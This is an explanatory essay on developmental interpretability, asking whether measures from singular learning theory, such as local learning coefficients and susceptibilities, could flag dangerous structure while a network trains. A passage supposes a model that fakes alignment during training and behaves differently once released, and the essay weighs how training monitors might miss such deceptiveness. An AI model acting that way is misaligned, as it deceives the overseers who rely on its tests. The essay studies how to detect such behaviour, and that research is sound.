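# Can developmental interpretability give early warning of dangerous structure in neural networks?

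## The proposal: watch structure form and catch danger early

Developmental interpretability is the study of how internal structure forms in a neural network during training. A group of mathematicians and AI safety researchers started it as a research programme in 2023, inspired by developmental biology, which explains a grown organism by following its development from the embryo. Most attempts to understand neural networks examine what the parts of a trained network do, but this group wanted to watch the parts form. They hoped this would let developers notice a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive while it was still forming, and act before anyone used the model.

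### What forms during training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. At each step of training, the network makes predictions on a batch of data, and an algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes how wrong they are and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The measure of error is called the loss, and the loss curve records it over the whole of training. A language model mostly learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers also save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A researcher can load an old checkpoint to examine the network as it was at that moment.

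Training gives a neural network structure that nobody designed. Structure here means organised parts of the computation that have an identifiable job. The standard example is the induction head. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain many attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If the text so far is A B C A B, the head raises the probability of C. To do this, it relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token just before it. C's position therefore records that B came before it. At the second B, the induction head searches for a position with that record and copies the token there, which is C.

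Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed this circuit through training in 2022, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses it as a case study of learning over time. In the models Olsson's team examined, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The loss curve showed only a small bump, but a narrower measure changed sharply. This measure is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, which isolates how much the model gains from having more text to look back on. The team also built the previous-token head's function into the architecture. With this change, single-layer models learned to use context in this way, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than they otherwise would. This is better evidence than timing alone, because it shows that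 making the circuit easier to form changes when the ability appears.

Using context is a capability, something a model can do. A disposition is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never write one. Dispositions are harder to detect, and Jesse Hoogland, one of the programme's founders, explained why in his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025). Two models can behave identically throughout training, one because it is aligned and the other because it is pretending to be, and behave differently only after release. Neither the loss nor any test that resembles training will distinguish them, but if they differ internally, examining their internals might.

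### The July 2023 proposal

The programme's founding document is *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden. They wrote it after a summit of AI safety researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The induction-head study inspired them, as did a study of "toy models of superposition", tiny networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions.

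In its "mundane" form, the programme would let developers detect when structure changes during training, localise the change to a subset of the parameters, and relate it to what the network already computes. For induction heads, developers would notice a reorganisation at around 2.5 billion tokens, trace it to a few attention heads, and recognise that these heads work with previous-token heads and help predict repeated text. The results would show evaluators, and researchers who analyse networks by hand, when and where to look. This would save them a great deal of labour, since nobody can inspect every component at every checkpoint.

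The authors' ideal scenario goes much further. Developers would intervene to stop misaligned values or dangerous capabilities, such as deceptiveness, from forming, or would abort the training run when they detected the transition.

These two versions need different standards of proof. A mistaken pointer for evaluators leads to an unnecessary test, but a mistaken instruction to abort wastes an expensive training run, and after a few such mistakes a developer will probably ignore the instrument. The modest version can succeed even if the strong one fails, and a result that supports the modest version may provide little evidence for the strong one.

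The authors focused on transitions, the comparatively rapid changes during training, because they thought these would be easy to spot, since some measurable quantities in physics diverge at a phase transition. They also hoped that the same transitions would recur across networks. They compared this to biology, which could not exist as a science if the organs of every mouse didn't fit together in the same way, even though each mouse is unique. In the 2025 talk, Hoogland added an argument about efficiency. A developing zebrafish embryo has far fewer branching points than final cell types, so studying the branchings is a quicker way for a biologist to understand the whole animal. The same may be true of networks.

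The strong version rests on four premises, each of which could turn out false while the others hold:

1. Dangerous structure forms in transitions that someone can detect.

2. The internal change comes before the behaviour it leads to.

3. Developers can tell a dangerous change from the many harmless ones.

4. Enough time remains, once they have done so, to act.

Much of the 2023 case for developmental interpretability as a safety tool relied on sudden changes during training. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a post from October 2023, the researchers wrote that they thought most of the risk lay in sudden, undesired changes to a model's values or capabilities. A reader asked why dangerous capabilities should arrive in discrete steps, when a useful subnetwork might strengthen gradually, with no definite moment of installation. The researchers replied that they did not necessarily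 expect every dangerous capability to show a phase transition, but that the ones that did were worse because nobody could anticipate them. This is a sensible reason to begin with abrupt changes, but it gives no grounds for thinking that deceptiveness would develop abruptly.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne who set the programme's direction, wrote in a forum discussion that performance in training and on tests lags behind a transition. In the toy models, the theory's own measures did seem to show earlier that a transition was under way, but he did not know whether this was early enough to catch structure as it started to form. Three years later, the evidence is firmer in places but the question is not settled. Barez and colleagues point to cases where a mechanism forms before the ability it supports, but they also report that nearly all such demonstrations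 are retrospective. Researchers study the completed mechanism and then search old checkpoints for its first traces, whereas someone monitoring a live run would not know what to search for.

A reader of *Announcing Timaeus*, the October 2023 post that launched a research organisation to pursue the programme, raised the problem of harmless changes. The reader objected that detecting and locating transitions sounded like an alarm that would fire all the time, and that only understanding them seemed useful for alignment. The objection is strong against the ideal scenario but weaker against the modest one, since an evaluator can work through a list of suspicious moments as long as the list is short.

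To allow action in time, a warning must come early enough for people to take the measurement, investigate it and decide what to do, while training continues or sits idle at some cost. According to Barez and colleagues, no published system yet monitors a run, intervenes when a quantity leaves its permitted range, and checks the outcome, end to end and at scale. An evaluator who only wants to know where to look needs less lead time. Knowing that a few attention heads changed at a certain step is useful even if the behaviour changed at the same step.

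### What counts as a phase transition

The 2023 documents use "phase transition" for at least three different things. The loosest meaning is a loss curve shaped like a backwards S, where the loss stays flat for a while, falls quickly and flattens again. The shape doesn't identify its cause, and even a very simple cause can produce it.

A model with two parameters, a and b, and loss ½(1 − ab)² has its lowest loss when ab = 1. Gradient descent changes a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). If both parameters start close to zero, both rates are also close to zero, and the loss barely falls. As a grows, it speeds up b, which speeds up a, and the loss drops fast until ab approaches 1. A plateau followed by a fast drop therefore requires only two parts that are useless without each other, which is roughly the situation of a previous-token head and an induction head.

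In Murfet's definition, a dynamical phase transition occurs when one critical point strongly influences the path of training for some time and another does so later. A critical point is a setting of the parameters at which the slope of the loss is zero, so training slows down nearby. The clearest case has two plateaus. In larger systems the plateaus may blur, as they do for induction heads, but Murfet thought it could still be reasonable to describe the path this way. The two-parameter model meets the definition because training lingers near a = b = 0 and ends where ab = 1.

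The strictest sense comes from singular learning theory and does not concern a training run at all. It concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, which never commits to one setting of the parameters. Such a learner spreads probability over all settings according to how well they explain the data, and this spread is the posterior. Hoogland explains the effect with a landscape of two valleys. Valley U is broad and has a slightly higher loss; valley V is narrow and has a lower one. For each valley the theory gives a free energy, approximately

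F = nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of data points, L is the average loss at the valley's best point, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower for broader, more degenerate valleys. The posterior gathers wherever F is lowest. With little data the complexity term can decide the matter, and U wins. The first term grows faster, so V wins in the end. The changeover comes where

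n(L_U − L_V) = (λ_V − λ_U) log n.

Suppose, for illustration, that V's loss is lower by 0.01 per data point and its λ is higher by 10. The two effects then balance at about 9,100 data points, and around that size most of the probability moves from one valley to the other. Physicists would call this a first-order phase transition.

The learner in this account changes as the amount of data grows, whereas a real network changes over steps of SGD, and a single run has only one set of weights at a time. Hoogland and his co-authors acknowledged in their proposal that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for an individual particle, and that a training run resembles a single particle. They still conjectured that most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions over training are phase transitions in the theory's sense. They reasoned that the geometry of the loss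 shapes both the path of SGD and the behaviour of the posterior.

In the comments under *Announcing Timaeus*, a reader asked whether anyone had established phase transitions, in the physicist's sense, outside toy networks. The reader agreed that S-shaped loss curves were common, but thought the curve for induction-like heads probably came from several interdependent components and had nothing to do with a shift in the minimum of some energy. Murfet replied by distinguishing dynamical transitions from Bayesian ones and explaining how the two might be connected. Given a dynamical transition from one critical point to another, one can ask whether there is an underlying Bayesian transition. With enough data, the only real requirement is that the local learning coefficient be higher at the later point. (By the balance above, if the later point V were both more accurate and simpler, the posterior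 would concentrate there from the start and no jump would occur.) Proving this for a realistic network is hard, but researchers can estimate the coefficient at both points and compare.

Murfet's group had done so for the toy model of superposition. For larger networks, he wrote that the existence of Bayesian transitions was "not established yet", though he was reasonably confident that they exist. By the end, he and the reader agreed that the toy cases with interdependent components were clear dynamical transitions, and the reader asked only that people say which sense of "transition" they meant.

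A monitor can raise an alarm over any measurable change, whether or not it is a phase transition in the mathematical sense. But the theoretical case for monitoring the local learning coefficient is strongest where the Bayesian picture describes real training. If an S-shaped curve arises only because some parts of the network can't develop until others have, the coefficient may still be informative, but experiments would have to show that. Barez and colleagues also describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and their contributions added up to an abrupt change in the whole network. A monitor tracking only the total would have recorded a transition, even though each head changed gradually. Their survey therefore uses the term loosely, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or in internal representations, without assuming that the two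 coincide or that either is discontinuous.

### Four ways to fail

Hoogland and his co-authors listed the simplest ways their programme could fail, which they called "Axes of Failure". Each would damage a warning system differently.

- Transitions might be too infrequent. Large structures such as induction heads would form in transitions, and almost everything else would build up gradually with no marker. A monitor would then stay silent while most of what matters took shape.

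- They might be too frequent, occurring almost constantly in some part of the network with no good way to sort them. This is the alarm that never stops.

- They might be too large, each involving most of the model. Detection would still work, but there would be nothing to localise, and an investigator would have to interpret the whole network afresh every time.

- They might be too isolated, with no meaningful way to fit the separate structures into an account of the finished model. An alarm for one self-contained dangerous circuit could survive this. An alarm for deceptiveness might not, if deceptiveness consists in how several ordinary abilities combine.

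The authors wrote that the existing literature gave them varying degrees of confidence about each of the four, and they discussed the evidence for only one, as an example. As evidence that transitions are not too large, they cited findings that networks can perform excellently even when training can adjust them only within a very low-dimensional subspace, and that researchers can prune many parameters without much harm. Both findings suggest that learning is fairly local, though neither experiment examined transitions directly.

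Murfet expected transitions of many sizes, from the arrival of in-context learning, which changes how the whole network computes, to a single feature settling into a crowded representation. He did not expect the small ones to overwhelm researchers with their number, since they are hard to see. The loss averages performance over many thousands of subtasks, so a circuit that serves one of them can appear without moving the curve much. He thought the programme could fail for the same reason. After the big transitions, which may need no new theory to find, there might be a wide gap in what can be detected, and every transition that matters for alignment might be so small that only heavy computation or very sophisticated tools could find it. This may be the most worrying possibility for a warning system, because early successes on induction heads would look the same whether or not the gap existed.

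A later reviewer considered the proposal one of the most interesting research agendas in alignment but doubted that it should centre on phase transitions. The reviewer thought singular learning theory might explain generalisation, meaning how a network behaves on data it has not seen, whether or not transitions occur. This mattered more to the reviewer, because alignment depends on training that generalises correctly. The reviewer also found two gaps in the theory. It did not connect ideal Bayesian inference, which no computer can carry out at this scale, to SGD or another practical algorithm, and it did not explain what is special about neural networks among all the models it covers. Participants in the exchange under the Timaeus announcement had tried to fill the first gap.

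The reviewer's complaint about the centre matters more for early warning than they spelled out. Suppose a model turns harmful because structure that formed long ago, for benign reasons, produces bad behaviour in circumstances that training never included. No new structure need form when the model becomes harmful, so a detector of transitions would have fired only once, early on, when the structure both was and appeared harmless.

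### From warning to steering

The 2023 plan included six months of "sanity checks," in which researchers would collect examples of transitions, examine networks at checkpoints around them, and compare the results with the structure present at the end of training. In February 2024, Timaeus reported that the theory's measures had detected transitions in the toy model of superposition and "hidden" transitions in two small transformers: a language model with 3 million parameters and a model with 50,000 that performed linear regression. The group said it was now substantially more confident.

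The researchers also began to speak of "developmental stages", because the new transitions were consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense but were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. A change in geometry was now enough to separate one stage from the next, even if it was gradual. They said they did not predict that all structure would form in such stages. This made the scientific claim easier to defend, but it removed some of the original appeal for safety, which had rested on catching sudden shifts. The full study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland et al., 2025), describes the match between geometric stages and changes in structure and behaviour as "suggestive evidence" of a link.

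By February 2025, a year after that first report, the aims had widened. Timaeus described its goal as understanding how patterns in training data shape the loss landscape, how the landscape shapes learning, and how learning determines which algorithms the finished model contains. It divided the work into "reading", which is interpretability, and "writing", which is choosing training data to produce the desired structure. Development remained central but was now one source of information among several. Newer tools such as susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to small changes in the data, can also be applied to a finished model.

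The nearer-term projects, in partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute, had little to do with early warning. One was about whether the theory could distinguish memorised test answers from real generalisation. The other was about how far anyone could compress a model's weights, which matters for preventing theft. The group acknowledged that its work validating the science had not yet shown that the science would improve safety.

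By September 2025, Hoogland was presenting "patterning" as the long-term hope. A developer would specify the properties a model should have and work backwards to the training data that would produce them, much as materials scientists try to design a substance with chosen properties. In this picture, a developer with enough understanding would rarely need to stop a bad run, because they would not have started it.

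In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus and researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team founded a larger non-profit. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) covered the launch under the organisation's first name, Sequent, which soon changed to Resolution. By August it had merged with Timaeus, raised $160 million and grown to nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations they cannot control. They are betting on several approaches, including singular learning theory and methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

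The founding statement of Resolution also says that the theory might show when intervening in training would influence behaviour most, but not what the behaviour should be. That still covers the timing half of the 2023 proposal. The strong version also needs a judgement that a particular change is dangerous before anyone aborts a run, and that judgement would have to come from somewhere else.

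## Measuring structure at each checkpoint

To detect a transition, developers need a quantity that they can compute at every checkpoint and compare with its earlier values. Developmental interpretability has relied mainly on two such quantities. The local learning coefficient (LLC) gives a single number for a whole network or one part of it, while susceptibilities show which components respond to which kinds of data. Researchers estimate both with a sampler that randomly shifts the parameters and records how the loss changes, so a badly tuned sampler makes both estimates unreliable.

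### Counting the directions that the data pin down

Take a checkpoint w* that sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss. Choose a small tolerance ε, and consider all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Call the volume of this region V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and the LLC describes how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as the number λ for which, when ε is very small,

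V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, and m is a positive integer that contributes only a slowly changing factor. When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. λ is the number of extra bits of information needed to halve an error that is already small.

If the loss rises as the square of the distance in all d directions, λ is d/2, so each direction contributes 1/2. A direction in which the loss doesn't change contributes nothing, and one in which it rises only as the fourth power of the distance contributes 1/4. The LLC is therefore a count of the directions in which the loss rises, weighted by how it rises in each. A lower value means a simpler solution, with more ways to change the parameters without changing what the network does.

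Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss exceeds the minimum by

K(u,v) = (u + v)².

Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss constrains only one direction in the two-parameter space, and the bottom of the valley is a line. The settings with K below ε form a strip of width √(2ε) around that line. Within any fixed neighbourhood, the strip's length hardly changes as ε decreases, so its area shrinks like ε^(1/2), and the LLC is 1/2.

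Networks with nearly the same training loss can have different LLCs. Lau's team trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with various learning rates, batch sizes and levels of momentum. Most of the training losses fell to almost zero, but the LLC estimates still differed, and were lower for the settings that gave better accuracy on new images.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC as

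λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over nearby samples − loss at w*),

where n is the number of data points and nβ is the inverse temperature. They draw the samples from a distribution whose density is proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

A higher nβ concentrates the samples where the loss L is low. A higher γ, the localisation strength, keeps them closer to the checkpoint.

This average works as a count because every constrained direction adds the same amount to it. When the loss along a direction is a parabola and localisation is weak, samples are on average 1/(2nβ) above the minimum. The steepness doesn't matter, because a steeper parabola keeps the samples closer to its centre. After multiplying by nβ, each constrained direction adds 1/2 and flat directions add nothing.

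The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. Starting from a copy of the checkpoint, each step changes the parameters by

Δw = −(η/2) [nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance η,

where η is the step size. The gradient ∇L, computed on a small batch of data, moves the parameters downhill. The γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise stops them from coming to rest. Researchers usually discard an initial "burn-in" period and average the loss over the rest. One such run is a chain, and each recorded setting is a draw.

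In practice, nβ and γ are finite, and this matters a great deal. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the value that a perfect sampler would return when the valley is exactly quadratic:

q = ½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ).

Here τ is the inverse temperature, r = 1/√γ is the radius that localisation allows, and the curvatures μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives. The result is a soft count of directions, in which a direction adds almost 1/2 if its curvature is well above 1/(τr²) and much less if it is well below.

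For K(u,v) = (u + v)², all four entries of the matrix are 2, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. When τr² is 10, the formula gives ½ × 40/41, or about 0.49. When τr² is 0.1, it gives ½ × 0.4/1.4, or about 0.14. The LLC is 1/2 in both cases.

At low values of τr², the estimate is roughly proportional to the sum of the curvatures. This sum is the Fisher trace, which measures how fast predictions change as the parameters move and takes less compute than the estimate. The estimate can therefore mislead anyone watching a training run. Suppose the loss in the example becomes 100 times steeper, so the larger eigenvalue rises from 4 to 400. The LLC is still 1/2, because the data still constrain only one direction. But at τr² = 0.1 the estimate jumps from 0.14 to 0.49 with the same sampler. The jump may be worth knowing about, but it isn't evidence of a newly constrained direction.

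Raising the temperature product does not always solve the problem. Ji's team computed the quadratic count for every attention head and feedforward block of Pythia-1B, an openly released language model with a billion parameters. The count kept growing, roughly as (τr²)^0.6, as τr² rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The curvatures had no gap between "constrained" and "free", so the count had no natural cutoff.

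### Susceptibilities: which component, and which data

A rise in a whole model's LLC does not show where in the model the change happened or what it concerns. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by borrowing from physics the idea of magnetic susceptibility, which measures how strongly a material responds to a weak external field. The equivalent of the field for a network is a small change in the data, such as a slightly larger share of computer code.

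The response is a change in a measurement on one component, C. This measurement, φ_C, is the rise in overall loss when only the parameters of C move and the rest stay fixed. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as the data shift, divided by nβ. It works out as

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, and the covariance runs over the sampled parameter settings. Researchers can therefore predict the response to a data change without retraining the network.

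They can also limit the data change to a single token in its context. Suppose three draws of an attention head's parameters raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For the same draws, the loss on the last word of "the cat … the cat" minus the overall loss is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance between these two sets of numbers is about 0.013, and the susceptibility is its negative, −0.013. Disturbing this head harms this prediction more than most, which suggests the head helps to make it. Baker's team call this "expression". A positive value suggests the head hinders the prediction, which they call "suppression".

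Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked these values through the training of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. Each token had 16 values, one for each attention head, whereas an LLC would have given one number for the whole model. The pattern across heads was enough to identify the known induction circuit. Up to a factor of nβ, a token's susceptibility approximates how fast the component's own LLC would change if that token became more common in its context.

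The 16 numbers give less extra detail than one might expect. At the end of training, a single pattern in which all the heads moved together explained 95% of the variance, and differences between heads made up the remaining 5%. Magnitudes are also hard to compare across data changes, because the unit for the size of a change is arbitrary. A developer therefore could not use the same alarm threshold for code, legal text and chemistry.

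### Choosing the settings

These measurements require at least eight choices. The settings below come from Wang and colleagues, who took the sampler settings from Baker's team.

| Choice | Setting | What a bad choice does |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation strength, γ | 300 | Too weak: draws reach other minima. Too strong: draws reflect the pull and not the data |
| Inverse temperature, nβ | 30 | Too low: the estimate follows total curvature. Too high: sampling is stable only with tiny steps |
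| Step size, η | 0.001 | Too small: the estimate stays near zero. Too large: the loss spikes and the estimate is too high or not a number |
| Batch size | 16 | Too small: noisy gradients make sampling unstable |
| Chains | 4 | Too few: nobody can check whether independent runs agree |
| Draws per chain | 100 | Too few: the loss is still climbing at the end, and the estimate is too low |
| Components | 16 attention heads | Changes in other parts, such as the token embeddings, go unmeasured |
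| Checkpoints | Maps at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 | A change can start and finish between two measurements |

With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, τr² is 0.1, the lower of the two values in the worked example. In the quadratic approximation, a direction needs a curvature well above 10 to count in full. The theoretically recommended β = 1/log n would give nβ = 30 for a dataset of only about 150 examples. The setting was evidently chosen to keep the sampler working, and the resulting number is best read as an index of local geometry, not as the LLC itself.

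Localisation involves a similar compromise. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as a region large enough to cover the minimum but too small to include its neighbours. In a large model there may be no such region. Ji and colleagues found that under standard settings SGLD moved each parameter of Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When they tightened localisation enough to preserve the predictions, the draws depended almost entirely on the pull towards the checkpoint. They eventually set an explicit boundary and used only the draws inside it.

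Researchers have to hold the sampler settings fixed when they compare checkpoints, because these settings strongly affect the result. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports an experiment on a single trained model in which only the sampler changed. The LLC estimate varied log-linearly with localisation strength, so two laboratories with different settings could report quite different LLCs for the same network.

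Finding settings that work throughout training usually takes a sweep. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) tried many combinations of step size, nβ and γ on several checkpoints to find one that was stable for all of them. This is reasonable for a completed run, but during a live run the later checkpoints do not exist yet. A developer must either tune on an earlier, similar run or risk having to change the settings midway, after which new measurements can't be compared with earlier ones.

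Some failures are easy to see. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) recommends plotting the loss along each chain and counting only the part after it levels off, since even a slow upward slope can mean the coefficient is seriously underestimated. Furman and Lau also use a check from exact samplers, which accept or reject each step according to its numerical error. SGLD skips that test, but researchers can still calculate how often its steps would pass. Furman and Lau aim for 90 to 95%; a lower rate suggests the steps are too large.

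Other failures leave no obvious sign. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) measured attention heads in a four-layer transformer. Plain SGLD, which Baker's team had used, sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate values. A variant called RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter, gave more consistent curves. It also failed conspicuously when the step size was too large, which is an advantage in a monitoring tool.

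The theory assumes that w* is a minimum, but checkpoints from the middle of training usually aren't at one. Ji's team work through a one-parameter example with loss ½(u − b)² and a checkpoint at u = 0, a distance b from the minimum. The sampler drifts towards the minimum, where the loss is lower than at the checkpoint, so the LLC estimate can be negative. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a distance of 0.2 is enough to give an estimate of about −0.06. A true LLC is never negative, so a negative estimate reveals the problem. A small enough displacement would lower the estimate but leave it positive, so the error would go unnoticed.

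### How far known answers support the estimates

Validating LLC estimates requires networks whose exact LLC is known, and the only suitable deep ones so far are deep linear networks. These multiply the input by one matrix after another, with no other operation in between. The whole network is equivalent to a single matrix, but its loss has the kind of degenerate valleys that ordinary networks have. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficients of deep linear networks.

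Furman and Lau generated many such networks at random, with up to 100 million parameters, and found that the estimates closely matched the formula. The estimates also matched when they first had to find a minimum by training. In small networks with ordinary nonlinear units, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower method that uses the full dataset at every step. They then rescaled adjacent layers over eight orders of magnitude, in ways that leave a network's behaviour unchanged, and the estimate stayed the same. However, they had to adjust the sampler by hand for each rescaling, which nobody could do for a real model.

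Their comparison was imperfect because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while the sampler measures the LLC at one particular solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They tested five samplers, on networks of up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate solutions and about 10,000 for more typical ones. Every sampler could be accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where the average was right. RMSProp-SGLD and a similar method were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked pairs of networks in the correct order more often, which matters more for a monitor than getting the exact values.

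Their results also show that a sampler's error depends on the local geometry. Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical solutions but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones, while RMSProp-SGLD overestimated it at typical ones. Degeneracy changes as a network trains, so the error may change too. The curve of LLC estimates could then bend even if the true LLC had not changed, and keeping the sampler's settings fixed across checkpoints would not prevent this.

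Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate this assumption. They describe the method's success as an open theoretical problem. The true LLC of a transformer is unknown, so the evidence for the estimates is that they are stable and agree with structure researchers have found by other means. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to calibrate the sampler on a deep linear network first and carry over the range of settings that worked. Susceptibilities have been tested even less. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation and write that the effect of the settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood".

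### What each checkpoint costs

A draw from SGLD takes about as much compute as one ordinary training step. Baker's team used four chains of 200 draws for their main measurements, so a single estimate on the whole model took about as much compute as 800 training steps, compared with the 50,000 steps used to train the model. Some researchers still find this too slow. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a rival measure of local volume that needs only a few samples and does not require the checkpoint to be near a minimum.

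Susceptibilities cost far more, because each component needs its own samples. Baker's team put the cost per checkpoint at roughly

m × C × (T + kF),

where m is the number of components, C is the number of draws (in the hundreds), T is the cost of a training step, k is the number of datasets and F is the cost of running the model forward once. For the 3-million-parameter model, they measured every head on every dataset at 29 checkpoints. This occupied ten A100 graphics processors for about 20 hours each, or roughly 7 processor-hours per checkpoint. Susceptibilities for individual tokens took about 200 processor-hours for one checkpoint of one model.

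For larger models, they report that measuring all 384 attention heads in each model costs about $2,000 per checkpoint for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. At that price, 29 checkpoints of the larger model would cost $145,000. They space checkpoints more widely as training goes on, and say the total is typically comparable to the cost of training. They think measuring fewer heads could reduce the total considerably.

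Measuring at widely spaced checkpoints saves money but shortens the warning time. In the 29-checkpoint schedule, the measurements are 100 steps apart at the start but 10,000 steps apart near the end, so a late change could be complete long before anyone measured it. A developer might estimate the whole-model LLC often and measure susceptibilities only when it changes. That would catch a change as large as the arrival of induction heads but miss a small circuit that barely affects the whole-model LLC. Murfet worried that the changes that matter for safety might all be like that small circuit.

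## Checking whether the measurement adds to the loss curve

Developers already log the loss, the size of the gradients and the size of the weights, which takes almost no extra compute. If those logs change at the same moments as the local learning coefficient (LLC), there is little reason to spend hundreds of training steps' worth of compute on sampling each checkpoint. The LLC is harder to justify over curvature, which takes more compute to measure than the loss but less than sampling. At common settings, the LLC estimate is roughly proportional to curvature. Ji and colleagues point out that any such estimate near a trained network is a function of curvature plus some corrections, so researchers have to compute both to find out whether the theory adds anything.

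### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers need to compare both the measurement and the loss curve with something they have identified by other means, such as a capability or circuit. Otherwise, they end up judging one by how well it reproduces the other.

Both signals should also come from the same checkpoints. A loss logged at every step will date a change more precisely than an LLC measured every thousand steps, even if the LLC contains more information. (For a developer on a fixed budget, of course, the denser log is a real advantage.)

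Researchers usually sweep the LLC's many sampler settings, so they should tune the baselines it is compared with just as much. The average loss is a weak baseline because it mixes thousands of subtasks. The loss on a well-chosen subset of the data is much stronger, and for forecasting induction heads, even a simple threshold on the loss is worth trying.

An evaluation should score how early a signal appears separately from how well it correlates with the capability. If a capability appears at step 10,000, a signal that jumps at the same step will correlate better with it than one that jumps at step 8,000, but only the earlier signal could have provided early warning.

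### Stages in two small transformers

The main evidence in the LLC's favour is the study behind Timaeus's report of "hidden" transitions. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) first described it in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, later revised as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The study used a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps, and a smaller regression model, trained for 500,000 steps. Each of the regression model's training sequences gave examples of a different linear rule, which the model had to infer to predict the next answer.

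The team estimated the LLC at each checkpoint and fitted a smooth curve through the estimates. They took the slope of this curve against the logarithm of the step count, since the LLC changes more slowly late in training. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the slope reached zero or came close to it. The boundaries therefore depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how close to zero the slope had to be, and the use of the logarithm. Once someone has fixed these choices, the procedure runs without human judgement. However, it only works in hindsight, because nobody can recognise a plateau until the curve has left it.

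The first version of the study gives the change in loss and in LLC over each stage. LM stands for the language model and LR for the regression model.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; learns common short sequences |
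| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts without using the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
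| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same decline continues |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change |

The loss curve clearly shows two of the eight boundaries, the ends of LR1 and LR2, and it shows none of the language model's four. The LLC therefore added six boundaries, which may or may not be meaningful.

To find out, the team looked for changes in behaviour and structure within each stage. The model's predictions most closely matched the frequencies of token pairs in the training data at the end of LM1, when they were 0.3 nats from the best possible score. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) Deleting the model's position information made no measurable difference to its loss before step 900, but afterwards the loss with and without that information diverged. During LM4, two second-layer heads began to behave as induction heads, and the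 model's use of context improved.

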